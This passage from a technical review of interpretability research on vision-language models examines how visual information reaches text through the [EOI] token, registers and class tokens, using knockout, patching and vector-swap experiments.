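| Emu3 | Nothing blocked | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | [EOI] | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| | Image tokens | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA | Nothing blocked | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| | [EOI] | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
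| | Image tokens | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The VQAv2 column gives accuracy, and the MS-COCO and Flickr30k columns score generated captions against human-written ones. The ImageNet column gives the neighbourhood overlap at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer, so it shows how much information about the animal reached the position where the model produces its answer.

It may seem odd that losing one token can do more damage than losing a thousand. The explanation is that blocking the image tokens closes only the direct route. [EOI] can still read the image, and the text can still read [EOI]:

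$$\text{image tokens} \rightarrow \text{[EOI]} \rightarrow \text{text}.$$

Blocking [EOI] closes this route, so the text tokens can get information about the image only from the image tokens, which in Chameleon hold little about the animal after the early layers. The model may also never have learned to extract much from the image tokens when processing text, since [EOI] was available throughout training.

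Chameleon 34B fits this account best. Its MS-COCO score falls from 0.47 to 0.01 without [EOI], but only to 0.46 without the image tokens.

Emu3 fits this pattern less well. Blocking [EOI] roughly halves its caption scores but leaves more than two-thirds of its ImageNet overlap. On VQAv2, Emu3 does worse without the image tokens (0.42) than without [EOI] (0.48), so a lot of information must reach the text directly. Token order may partly explain this. [EOI] comes before the question, so what it stores can't depend on the question, whereas a text token in "How many cups are on the table?" can attend to the patches that show the table.

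In the Chameleon 7B row, blocking all of the image tokens cuts the caption scores by about half. Another test suggests that this may not be evidence for a similar direct route, because blocking only the last image token caused most of the drop. The MS-COCO score fell from 0.48 to 0.32, compared with 0.27 when all of the image tokens were blocked, and the Flickr30k score fell from 0.34 to 0.20, compared with 0.17.

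Nearly all the damage from blocking the image tokens might come from one token that holds almost no information about the animal but receives a huge share of the attention. That token may carry other information that captions need, or removing such a heavily attended token may disrupt the model regardless of what the token contains. Serra and colleagues conclude that no special token except [EOI] plays a significant role, but losing a third of the caption score seems significant.

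Information about the animal seems to travel through [EOI], since blocking that token cut the ImageNet overlap to 0.01. Some of the drop could come from the disruption that blocking a heavily attended token can cause, but two results count against this as the main explanation. Blocking the 32nd token, which dominates attention for several layers, changed almost nothing, and blocking the last image token left the overlap at 0.46.

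LLaVA's score of 0.00 on VQAv2 with its image tokens blocked suggests that the intervention stopped it from producing usable answers at all. Many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had only lost access to the picture should still get some right by guessing. Pixtral and VILA-U scored 0.37 and 0.39 with their image tokens blocked, while Janus also scored 0.00. The more informative result is that blocking [EOI] hardly affected LLaVA, Janus, or VILA-U: on VQAv2, LLaVA stayed at 0.80, Janus stayed at 0.51, and VILA-U went from 0.71 to 0.72.

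### Swapping one animal for another

To see whether a different vector at [EOI] produces a different answer, the researchers picked 20 kinds of animal by hand and arranged them in ten pairs, such as alligator with camel, flamingo with great grey owl, and proboscis monkey with Siberian husky. They used 100 photographs of each. For a pair like alligator and camel, the procedure was:

1. Run the model on a photograph of a camel, followed by "This animal is a", and save the [EOI] vector at every layer.
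2. Run the model on a photograph of an alligator with the same prompt.
3. At one chosen layer, replace the alligator's [EOI] vector with the camel's vector from that layer. The image tokens still come from the alligator.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the probabilities for the next word.
5. Repeat for each layer.

Chameleon 34B refused to complete the original prompt, so its version began with an instruction to answer in a single word, number or short phrase.

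Serra and colleagues scored the results in two ways. One was the overlap between output distributions introduced earlier, the sum of the smaller probabilities. In an invented example, the camel photograph might normally give "camel" 0.7, "horse" 0.2 and "llama" 0.1, while the edited alligator run gives "camel" 0.6, "alligator" 0.3 and "horse" 0.1. The overlap is $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$, so an overlap of 0.7 can leave the original animal with a substantial probability.

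The other score was the proportion of photographs for which the new animal became more likely than the original one.

| Model | Highest overlap with the target output | New animal more likely than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B and 34B | 0.86 | About 90% |
| Emu3 | 0.70 | About 75% |
| LLaVA | No change from the edit | Never |

The percentages compare only two names. If "camel" rose to 10% and "alligator" fell to 5%, the edit would count as a success even if the model's top answer were "horse". This is unlikely to be the usual outcome in Chameleon, because the overlap there is high. It is a bigger concern for Emu3, where the edit also failed on about a quarter of the photographs.

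The edit's effect depended heavily on the layer. It had no significant effect in the earliest layers, because [EOI] had not yet gathered information from the image and would still receive it from the alligator's image tokens in later layers. The edit became effective about 30% of the way through the network, around layer 10 of 32 in Chameleon 7B and layer 14 of 48 in Chameleon 34B.

In both Chameleon models, the effect fell rapidly after about 70% of the network's depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer, because the last token of the prompt had already received the information it used from [EOI]. The decline was more gradual in Emu3, which suggests that its text tokens keep drawing information from [EOI] throughout the second half of the network. Edits to Chameleon can therefore work across roughly the middle 40% of the layers, whereas the full-stop swap in DeepSeek-Coder worked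 well in only one layer.

LLaVA's failure is expected given the knockout results. Its text tokens don't need [EOI], and its [EOI] vector holds little information about the animal, so the swap leaves the alligator information in the positions the text tokens read and adds little about the camel. Pixtral and Janus behaved the same way. Visual information in adapted models is usually spread across many image tokens, which is why *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) applies its steering vectors at every position.

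The swap also doesn't require scaling up the inserted vector to get an effect, a common problem in steering experiments. Each vector comes from a real photograph, so it has a size and direction that the model might produce at [EOI] anyway. The combination is unusual, though, because a camel's summary now follows an alligator's image tokens.

### How much of the picture changed?

The swap replaced everything stored at [EOI], and Serra and colleagues measured only which animal the model named in the next word. This supports a narrower claim than the one in their published abstract, which says the interventions give "fine-grained control" over image semantics and the text that follows. The researchers did not try to change a single attribute, such as the colour of a bird, while keeping the species. They also did not edit one object in a picture that contained several, ask open-ended questions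 after the edit, or check other facts about the same image.

The choice of animals also makes the test easier. The researchers wanted variety, and most pairs are very different, such as a bald eagle with a barn spider or a hippopotamus with a jaguar. A test with two breeds of dog would better show whether the edit can carry fine distinctions.

Suppose the original photograph shows three flamingos in shallow water, and the inserted vector comes from a photograph of one owl on a branch. After the edit, Chameleon says "owl". A researcher could then ask what colour the bird is, how many birds there are and what is behind them. There are at least three possible outcomes:

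- The model describes one grey bird on a branch. The edit has replaced the whole picture, as far as the text is concerned.
- The model describes three grey owls standing in water. The species came from [EOI], and the number and setting came from the image tokens.
- The model says "owl" but still describes pink feathers and long legs. The edit has changed little more than the name.

The experiment as it stands couldn't distinguish these three outcomes. The knockout results suggest the first for Chameleon 34B, which could write captions almost as well with the image tokens blocked. Emu3 might be closer to the second, because it does worse on questions when it can't read the image tokens. These are guesses, because knockout removes a source of information while the swap leaves two conflicting sources, and a model could handle that conflict in ways that knockout wouldn't reveal.

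There is some reason to think the edit does more than favour a word. The inserted vector comes from [EOI], which precedes "This animal is a", so the vector could not depend on the request for a name, but it must have contained information useful for answering it. Still, the researchers used similar wording for every photograph, and [EOI] might just make the animal's name available in advance. A question such as "Does this animal lay eggs?" would be a better test, because the alligator and the camel require different answers and neither answer is the animal's name.

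### Why only some models have a narrow gate

Serra and colleagues call [EOI] a "narrow gate" when most visual information reaches the text through it. To explain why it appears in Chameleon and Emu3, they point out that these models learn to generate both images and text, don't start from a pretrained language model, and use an image encoder that has not learned to align pictures with words.

Generating images can't be enough to create a gate, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images and neither depends on [EOI]. The researchers suggest that a text-aligned encoder combined with a pretrained language model may be sufficient to prevent a gate from forming. This makes sense because, if SigLIP's vectors already encode "camel", a text token can read that directly. With VQ-GAN codes, the model has to infer "camel" from a collection of brown textures and store the result somewhere.

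The comparison can't establish which feature matters most, because Chameleon and Emu3 have all three, and the models without a gate have a pretrained language backbone and, in most cases, an encoder that learned from captions. To separate the causes, someone would have to train a model from scratch with a text-aligned encoder, or attach a plain VQ-GAN to a pretrained language model. Size doesn't look like the explanation, since the gate appears in models with 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters but not in others with 7 and 12 billion.

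### Training the gate away

The researchers also removed the dependence on [EOI] by fine-tuning Chameleon 7B and Emu3 while blocking text tokens from reading [EOI], so the models had to get visual information from the image tokens instead. The training set had only 15,000 examples, half from VQAv2 and half from a set of instructions about images. With 128 examples per update, one pass through the data takes fewer than 120 updates. They trained only LoRA's small added matrices.

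If so little training can let image information reach the text by another route, the architecture doesn't force these models to use [EOI]. The original training must have made the [EOI] route easier. It is less clear whether the image tokens held enough information all along or began to keep more during fine-tuning, because the added matrices could change both how the model processes the image and how the text tokens attend to it.

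Serra and colleagues warn that a model whose account of an image depends on one token is vulnerable to manipulation and bias. Anyone able to alter Chameleon's internal vectors could make it misreport an unchanged picture by editing just one of more than a thousand positions. Someone without access to the vectors would need another method, perhaps adjusting the pixels until the [EOI] vector resembled one from a different scene. The swap experiment doesn't show how hard that would be.

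Masked fine-tuning is one possible defence, and the researchers propose a text-aligned encoder as another. However, a model that can work without [EOI] may still use it when it is available. In the invented comma example, changing the comma flipped the result even though the model didn't need the comma. Anyone relying on masked fine-tuning for protection should check afterwards that the model can answer questions without [EOI], and also repeat the swap with the block removed.

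Since [EOI] gathers visual information early, a system could save memory and computation by discarding the image tokens after about the first third of the network. Chameleon 34B looks well suited to this, but Emu3 would probably lose accuracy on detailed questions.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the [EOI] swap in a more recent native multimodal model. *Emu3.5* (2025), the successor to Emu3, is an obvious candidate. It can produce illustrated instructions, such as cooking tutorials, that alternate between pictures and text. These contain several images, so a researcher could also test whether editing the token after one image changes how the model describes the others.

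In related work on a different question, *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) examines whether models that both read and generate images can use a new concept across tasks. It finds that this depends on where the concept enters.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) also uses Emu3, to study how training on images affects reasoning about text. The researchers edited the internal vectors of Emu3-Chat, the developers' own question-answering version, along a chosen direction, which is a different kind of edit from the [EOI] swap.

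In Emu3-Chat, the edit selectively reduced performance on spatial tasks when applied in either layers 0 to 7 or layers 24 to 31, using a direction computed from artificial image tokens. When the researchers recomputed the direction from real photographs, the effect at layer 3 grew from 14.0 to 24.4 percentage points, while the effect in layers 24 to 31 disappeared. A repeat of the [EOI] swap in a newer model should therefore take its vectors from real photographs, as the original swap did.

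## Why does the same edit fail in most other vision-language models?

In most vision-language models, later tokens draw image information from many vectors at once. LLaVA-1.5, for example, has 576 image tokens, each covering one patch. Overwriting [EOI] did nothing in LLaVA because the text doesn't depend on it. Overwriting a single image token instead would still have little effect, since the other 575 would be unchanged.

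Suppose, using invented numbers, that a later token gets a banana's colour by averaging 50 image tokens, each with a weight of 0.02 and a value of +1, for blue. Changing one of them to −1, for yellow, lowers the average from 1 to 0.96. To make the average negative by changing only that token, the editor would have to set it below −49, far beyond anything a real picture would produce.

### One token against the whole sequence

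*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* measured this with pictures that contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a blue banana. The researchers saved each model's vectors from a run on a yellow banana, then inserted them into a run on the blue one, at about the layer where "blue" first overtakes "yellow". They did this for 100 colour questions in each of nine models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

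| Vectors replaced | Answers that changed from the pictured colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| Every token | 60–84% |

In seven of the nine models, replacing the image tokens had at least 97% of the effect of replacing everything. The figure was 81% in InternVL2 and 70% in Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, replacing the image tokens changed 57 answers, replacing the text tokens changed none, and replacing both changed 82. Some of the colour information had apparently reached the text tokens by that layer. It was too weak to change an answer by itself, but it kept the answer "blue" in about 25 cases where the image tokens now indicated yellow.

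This is good evidence about where the model stored the blue, but weaker evidence that an editor can write in a new colour. The model would also answer "yellow" if it lost the colour information altogether, so a patch that only destroyed "blue" might score just as well. Inserting vectors from a red banana would distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers attribute the last token's failure to visual information being spread across the image. Timing may be just as important. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) traced when visual information reaches the position that produces the answer. They used pictures with an unexpected object, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They turned each picture grey, which weakened the evidence for the unexpected object, and patched vectors from the grey version into the run on the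 original, a few layers at a time.

In all eleven models tested, patching the image positions in the earliest layers reproduced the whole effect, while patching the answer position reproduced none of it. Patching the answer position began to have the larger effect between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. For LLaVA-1.5 this happened at 58%, whereas in the blue-banana experiment "blue" overtook "yellow" at 42%. A last token patched that early can still pick up "blue" from the unpatched image tokens in later layers. Editing the last token can therefore work in some models, but only after most of the visual evidence has reached it.

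### The background around an object

Editing all the tokens that cover an object can also fail if the question is about where the object is. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, what colour the square to the left of the middle one was. Qwen2-VL 7B represented each picture as a 12-by-12 grid of tokens, and each square covered a 2-by-2 block of them.

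The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a square's tokens whether it was on the left, in the middle or on the right. When they applied the classifier to the empty background, it labelled the tokens in vertical strips, so those above and below the left-hand square also registered as "left". The vision encoder had spread information about the layout well beyond the objects' own tokens.

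They then exchanged the left and right positions in the model's vectors. They took replacement vectors from a second picture, chosen so that each inserted square had the same colour as the one it replaced and only the position information changed. Swapping only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer at any layer. When they also swapped the tokens of the background strips, the model named the square on the opposite side. This worked on the encoder's output and in the language model's layers up to layer 24 of 28.

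Position seems more widely distributed than identity. Vankadaru and DuTell found that in ten of their eleven models, greying out only the contradicting object reduced the evidence for it more than greying out everything else did. Greying out an area of the same size elsewhere had almost no effect. Editing an object's own tokens might therefore change its identity but not its position.

The language model can also rebuild part of the layout. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square at the centre of an otherwise empty picture, and the background tokens with those of a blank picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Swapping only the squares' tokens, which had failed in the intact model, now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20, because the background no longer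 carried conflicting position information.

Editing all the image tokens can improve answers about real photographs. The researchers added the classifier's position directions to every image token, which strengthened the layout signal without specifying an answer. Qwen2-VL 2B's accuracy on questions about photographs rose from 60% to 82%, and the edit corrected 54.5% of its earlier mistakes, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The researchers chose the edit's strength separately for each question, so these figures are best-case results.

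### The route depends on the question

Earlier studies disagreed about whether the last token reads a picture directly or through the words of the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues found both routes in the same model in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They ran Qwen3-VL 4B on pairs of pictures for which the same question had different answers. In every layer, they replaced the question tokens' vectors with those from the run on the second picture, but kept the image tokens' vectors from the first.

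| Question | Answers matching the second picture: drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98% | 91% |
| Where in the picture is the object? | 0% | 90% |

To find out when the information moves, they patched one layer at a time. They scored each patch by how far it raised the probability of the second picture's answer:

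$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}} - p_{\text{first}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{first}}$ and $p_{\text{second}}$ are that answer's probabilities in ordinary runs on the first and second pictures, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ is its probability after the patch. On this scale, as on Marks and Tegmark's, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete one. For object names, patching the image tokens worked throughout the network, and patching the question tokens never did. For relative position, patching the image tokens worked in the early layers, but from the middle layers onwards the question tokens controlled the answer.

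An edit to the image tokens at layer 25 might therefore change "cat" to "dog" but leave "left of the chair" alone. When the researchers listed the permitted answers in the prompt, naming an object began to depend on the question's tokens, but paraphrasing the question made no difference.

Salazar and colleagues also found that a position can hold the right information without influencing the answer. They replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question tokens' vectors from a run on the real picture. The model then named the object correctly for all the drawn shapes and 82% of the photographs. So the question tokens contained the object's identity, but they couldn't override the image tokens when a real picture was present. A classifier trained on those question tokens might identify the object easily and mislead someone into expecting an edit there to work.

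Attention knockout is misleading for a related reason. Preventing the last token from reading the image lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any of the three tasks. One of those tasks was object naming, where the patching results show that the model normally uses this direct route. With the route blocked, the information could still reach the last token through the question.

### When there are two copies

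Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured how long two usable copies of the visual information exist. They blurred photographs, darkened them or added noise until models answered questions wrongly. They then restored selected vectors to their values for the clean photograph and checked whether the models answered correctly again.

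In the first language-model layer tested, restoring all the image tokens repaired 92–100% of the answers, while restoring all the tokens after the image repaired 1–3%. By the last layer tested, the proportions had reversed. A "redundancy band" lay in between, where either set was enough for at least half of the repairs.

| Model | Total layers | Restoring text works from layer | Restoring the image works until layer | Width of band |
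|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 4.4 |

The fractions come from interpolating between layers. Restoring the text vectors in the degraded run gives the model clean text vectors and degraded image vectors, which is the same combination as degrading the image vectors in the clean run. Inside the band, an editor could therefore damage every image token of a clean picture and usually still get the original answer. Damaging only the text tokens would usually leave the answer unchanged too, so this is the "or" gate described earlier, with hundreds of tokens on each side.

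The bands are narrow, so this kind of redundancy can explain failures in only a few layers. They also come early in LLaVA-1.5, well before the 58% depth that Vankadaru and DuTell found. The two measurements are compatible because Bhutani and colleagues count information as having reached the text when it arrives at any token after the image, including the question and answer options. They also used only multiple-choice questions, which, according to Salazar and colleagues, encourage the route through the text.

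Another of their results seems to conflict with the idea that visual information is widely spread. In four models with image encoders, restoring 12 to 23 encoder tokens gave half the benefit of restoring all of them. LLaVA-1.5 needed about 15 of its 576 tokens, or about 127 when the researchers restored them in random order.

But they chose those tokens using the clean picture. They multiplied the difference between each token's clean and degraded vectors by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer was to that token. They had to repeat this for every picture and question, whereas [EOI] is always in the same place. Restoring a true answer may also be easier than inserting a false one, because the unrestored tokens still contain a degraded version of the same picture.

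### Self-repair

With redundancy, a second copy already exists before the edit. In *self-repair*, later parts of a network change their contribution after an earlier part has been disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a text-only language model that was recalling facts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt, another attention layer compensated. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and might be expected to teach a network to cope with losses.

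*Copy Suppression* (2023) identified two mechanisms in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Certain attention heads copy the name to the output. Others suppress it by lowering the logits of words the model is already about to predict. If the copying heads add 3 to the name's logit and the suppressing heads subtract 1, disabling the copying heads lowers the logit by only 2, because the suppressing heads no longer have anything to suppress.

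In the experiment, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads instead attended more to the name when the copying heads were disabled, and raised its score themselves.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in Pythia 1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and found it in many heads in later layers. It also appeared in other model sizes and families, but it did not fully repair the affected heads.

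Backups are hard to find because they may do little in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for them by disabling the main components first, then ranking the others by how much more damage their removal causes than it did in the intact model. On the name task, adding the heads found this way to the known circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

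*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that each component has a fixed tendency to compensate, which is present all the time, rather than a backup that switches on after damage. On this account, zeroing, averaging and swapping reveal that tendency by changing the input by different amounts. If so, components would partly offset even a small edit.

The rerouting that Salazar and colleagues observed in Qwen3-VL is stronger than most self-repair in text models, since accuracy hardly changed. But self-repair isn't needed to explain why the [EOI] swap fails in LLaVA. It is more relevant to edits that change a route the model does use and still have a smaller effect than expected.

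### What delimiters do in these models

The markers around images have a different use in models without a narrow gate. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding Through Delimiter Token Scaling*, studied prompts with several images, where models often mix up the contents. One model said that a man was riding a bicycle in both of two pictures when he appeared only in the second. The researchers multiplied the delimiters' vectors at a chosen layer by a number $\lambda$ greater than 1:

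$$x_{\text{new}} = \lambda x \quad \text{for delimiter tokens only}.$$

In the unedited model, the tokens of each image attend strongly to that image's own delimiter. The delimiter adds something similar to each of them, which works like a shared label. Scaling the delimiter increases both the attention it receives and the size of the addition. Attention weights must add up to 1, so less attention is left for other images. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, attention from the third image to the first two fell by about half, while attention within the third image hardly changed.

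Under the left-to-right mask, image tokens can attend only to delimiters that come before them. The marker that labels an image must therefore precede it, so it can't contain a summary of what the image shows. Scaling that marker makes the boundaries between images clearer, but editing it can't make the model perceive an alligator as a camel.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B |
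|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | +3.2 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| MuirBench | +5.1 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| MIRB | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| QBench2 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The table shows score changes in points. Across nine models and four benchmarks, 33 of 36 scores rose, and the other three fell by less than a point. Many of the gains are small, and Lee and colleagues tuned the scaling for each model on a tenth of the test questions, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The larger gains are more convincing. On Mantis, the models with 72 and 78 billion parameters still improved, by 1.4 and 1.9 points.

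The delimiters matter even without scaling. Removing them from Qwen2.5-VL 3B's input lowered its Mantis score from 59.9 to 53.5. Replacing them with other special tokens lowered it almost as much, and scaling the replacements didn't help. LLaVA-OneVision, where the [EOI] swap failed, improved slightly on all four benchmarks when the researchers scaled the line breaks that separate its images. A token can therefore help a model organise its visual input without holding the content of any image.

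### Editing every image token

If the content is spread over the image tokens, the obvious solution is to edit all of them. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, did this to remove objects from captions. They took a text vector $t$ for a word such as "chair" and subtracted its direction from every image token $x$ that pointed partly the same way:

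$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \alpha\,\frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t \quad \text{if } x \cdot t > 0.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the "chair" component exactly. The LLaVA experiments used $\alpha = 3.5$, which turns a component of +1 into −2.5, so the edit pushes the vector away from "chair" instead of leaving it neutral.

| Object removed from the caption | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
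| One the model had hallucinated | 83% | 86% |
| One really in the picture | 16% | 7% |

The method is useful for correcting captions because it rarely removes real objects. That also makes it a weak way to change what a model reports seeing. Even an edit to every image token removed a real object from LLaVA's caption only 7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that real objects are harder to remove than hallucinated ones because they are represented more strongly in the image vectors. Their settings also contribute to the difference, because they avoided edit strengths that damaged the rest of the caption. With a much larger $\alpha$, both real and hallucinated objects disappeared, but the captions became nonsense.

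Vankadaru and DuTell found that removing an image's influence is easier than strengthening it. In three LLaVA models, they deleted 256 directions from all the image tokens. This reversed 34–42% of the answers that had followed the picture, but only 3–5% of those that had followed the model's expectations. They also identified 20 attention heads that write the picture's evidence into the answer. Tripling the deviation of those heads' outputs from their average recovered 12–33% of the answers that had followed expectation over the picture, depending on the model. This worked less reliably on a second set of pictures.

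### Pictures that enter at several layers

Some newer models make a single edit even harder because they supply the picture more than once. DeepStack and models based on its design feed image vectors in at the start of the language model, then add more at the next few layers. If someone edits only the first set, the next layer may bring the original picture back.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry matters by giving the models conflicting versions of the same photograph. They recoloured one object from red to blue in the vectors for either the first entry or the later ones, changing only the tokens over that object.

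| Model | Answers changed by editing the first entry | Answers changed by editing the later entries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack 7B | 5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 74% | 0% |

The models share a general design but respond to opposite edits. Du and colleagues can't say why, because the models differ both in their training and in what each entry supplies. For instance, DeepStack's later entries supply the picture at higher resolution, while Qwen3-VL's supply features from earlier stages of the image encoder.

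When DeepStack's first and later entries disagree, the later ones decide most of its answers, but it can still answer most questions about objects' attributes without them. On a separate set of such questions, it scored 79.5% with everything intact, 77.9% with the later entries set to zero, and 76.1% with the first entry set to zero.

An entry's influence can also vary within one model. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL 32B drawings of striped shapes and changed the direction of the stripes in the later entries only. This switched 20% of the answers when the first entry was sharp, but 81% when it was slightly blurred. The blur caused no mistakes when the entries agreed. Testing only sharp pictures would have underestimated the influence of the later entries.

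## Do class and register tokens in image encoders give the same control?

CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, labels a picture by comparing the class token's final vector with a vector for each possible label. Replacing a cat picture's final vector with a dog picture's gives the cat picture whatever label the dog picture would have received. This is true by construction, because the comparison uses nothing else from the picture. The [EOI] swap was informative because later layers could still use the original animal's image tokens, so a comparable test in an encoder has to change the class token or a register partway through.

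Most of the evidence on class and register tokens supports weaker claims than that editing them controls what the model perceives. A token may contain information about the whole image that the model never uses. Or the model may use that information, but an editor may not be able to replace it with information they choose.

### How the class token fills up

The class token starts as the same learned vector for every picture, and in each layer it adds information from the patches through attention. In one version of CLIP, it gathers most of this information in the last layers. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, trained simple classifiers to predict the image's class from different tokens at each layer. Until the last layers, classifiers that used the average of the ordinary patches did better than those that used the class token. Swapping the class token halfway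 through this model would probably do little, because the token would still collect most of its information from the original patches afterward.

### Global information in the background

Most of the evidence in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large encoders reuse patches as storage comes from DINOv2, a family of encoders trained on pictures without labels or captions. In its largest model, which has 40 layers, most patch vectors had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These outliers separated from the rest around layer 15, usually in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. The classifiers that Darcet and colleagues trained on single vectors scored as follows:

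| Vector used | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on types of aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| High-norm patch | 69.0% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8% | 17.1% |

The aircraft result is more convincing because a random patch may show only sky. For local detail, however, ordinary vectors did better than high-norm ones. A classifier could recover a patch's position in the picture 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector and 22.8% from a high-norm one.

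Retraining DINOv2 with four register tokens raised its ImageNet accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.8%. But the score of an object-finding method that depends on local detail rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs. (Some work on language models uses "register" for a few directions that hold a variable's value, which is a different idea.)

### Moving the activity without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a few neurons create the outliers. In a 12-layer version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one MLP were consistently very active at outlier patches. To make a "test-time register", the researchers:

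1. Find the neurons in the early layers with the highest average activity at outlier patches.
2. Add a blank token, with all its values set to zero, to the input.
3. Copy each neuron's highest activation to the blank token, and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

The high-norm vector then forms at the new token instead of in the picture. In DINOv2, a classifier trained on this token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as one trained on an outlier patch. One trained on a patch from the centre of the picture reached 73.3%. OpenCLIP's own accuracy didn't change. The researchers could choose where the encoder stored its global information, but that information still came from the picture.

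### Not every encoder stores information this way

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the classifier tests on more models. In each model, they counted the 2% of patches with the largest norms as outliers, even if the model had no distinct high-norm group.

| Encoder | Whole-image vector | High-norm patch | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
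| DINOv2, giant | 81.6% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| DeiT3, medium | 81.1% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Swin, small | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| PVT, b2 | 80.9% | 63.5% | 69.3% |

Outliers appear even in the base version of OpenCLIP, a fairly small model, although Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large models. PVT and Swin process images at several resolutions and have no class token, so their whole-image vector is an average of the patches. In PVT, high-norm patches hold less information about the image's class than ordinary ones, so an editor can't assume that an unusually large vector is a summary.

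Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested whether registers add anything to the class token. In the base version of DINOv2, a classifier using the class token and the average patch scored 85.07%, compared with 84.92% when all four registers were added. The registers may largely duplicate the information in the class token, in which case editing one copy could leave the other intact.

### Does the encoder use what the registers hold?

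Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this by restricting attention in the last layer of DINOv2 models with registers. The class token's attention output there is a sum of two parts:

$$o_{\text{class}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j ,$$

where $a$ is the attention weight and $v$ the content that the class token reads. They removed one part at a time and checked how well the remainder preserved the similarities between different images.

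In the small and base models (21 million and 86 million parameters), the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the giant model (1.1 billion parameters), the registers alone came closer than the patches did. For one picture, the patch part was nearly at right angles to the full output (cosine similarity −0.009). In the two largest models, a classifier trained on the full output also did poorly when it received only the patch part.

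Registers are therefore a more promising place to edit in large DINOv2 models than in small ones. However, Lappe and Giese only removed information and did not replace it. They also restricted only the last layer, and the registers may have already received information from the patches in earlier layers.

In the giant model without registers, most of the final class-token vector came from the class token's own vector in the previous layer, with only small corrections from the patches. A class-token swap shortly before the end should therefore survive better there than in the smaller models, where the last layer changes the vector substantially.

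Cosine similarity can understate the size of a register swap. In the giant model, the largest register's vectors for different pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, so they look almost identical, but a few extreme values dominate that figure. The encoder rescales each vector before attention, which shrinks those values and makes the differences between pictures easier to use.

### What happens when the storage is removed

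Jiang and colleagues found that setting the outlier-producing neurons to zero, without moving their activity elsewhere, lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. They also report that an attention bias, a constant term added to the attention calculation, can take the outliers' place. A constant holds no information about the image, so part of the drop must come from losing somewhere for surplus attention to go, rather than from losing the global information stored in the outliers.

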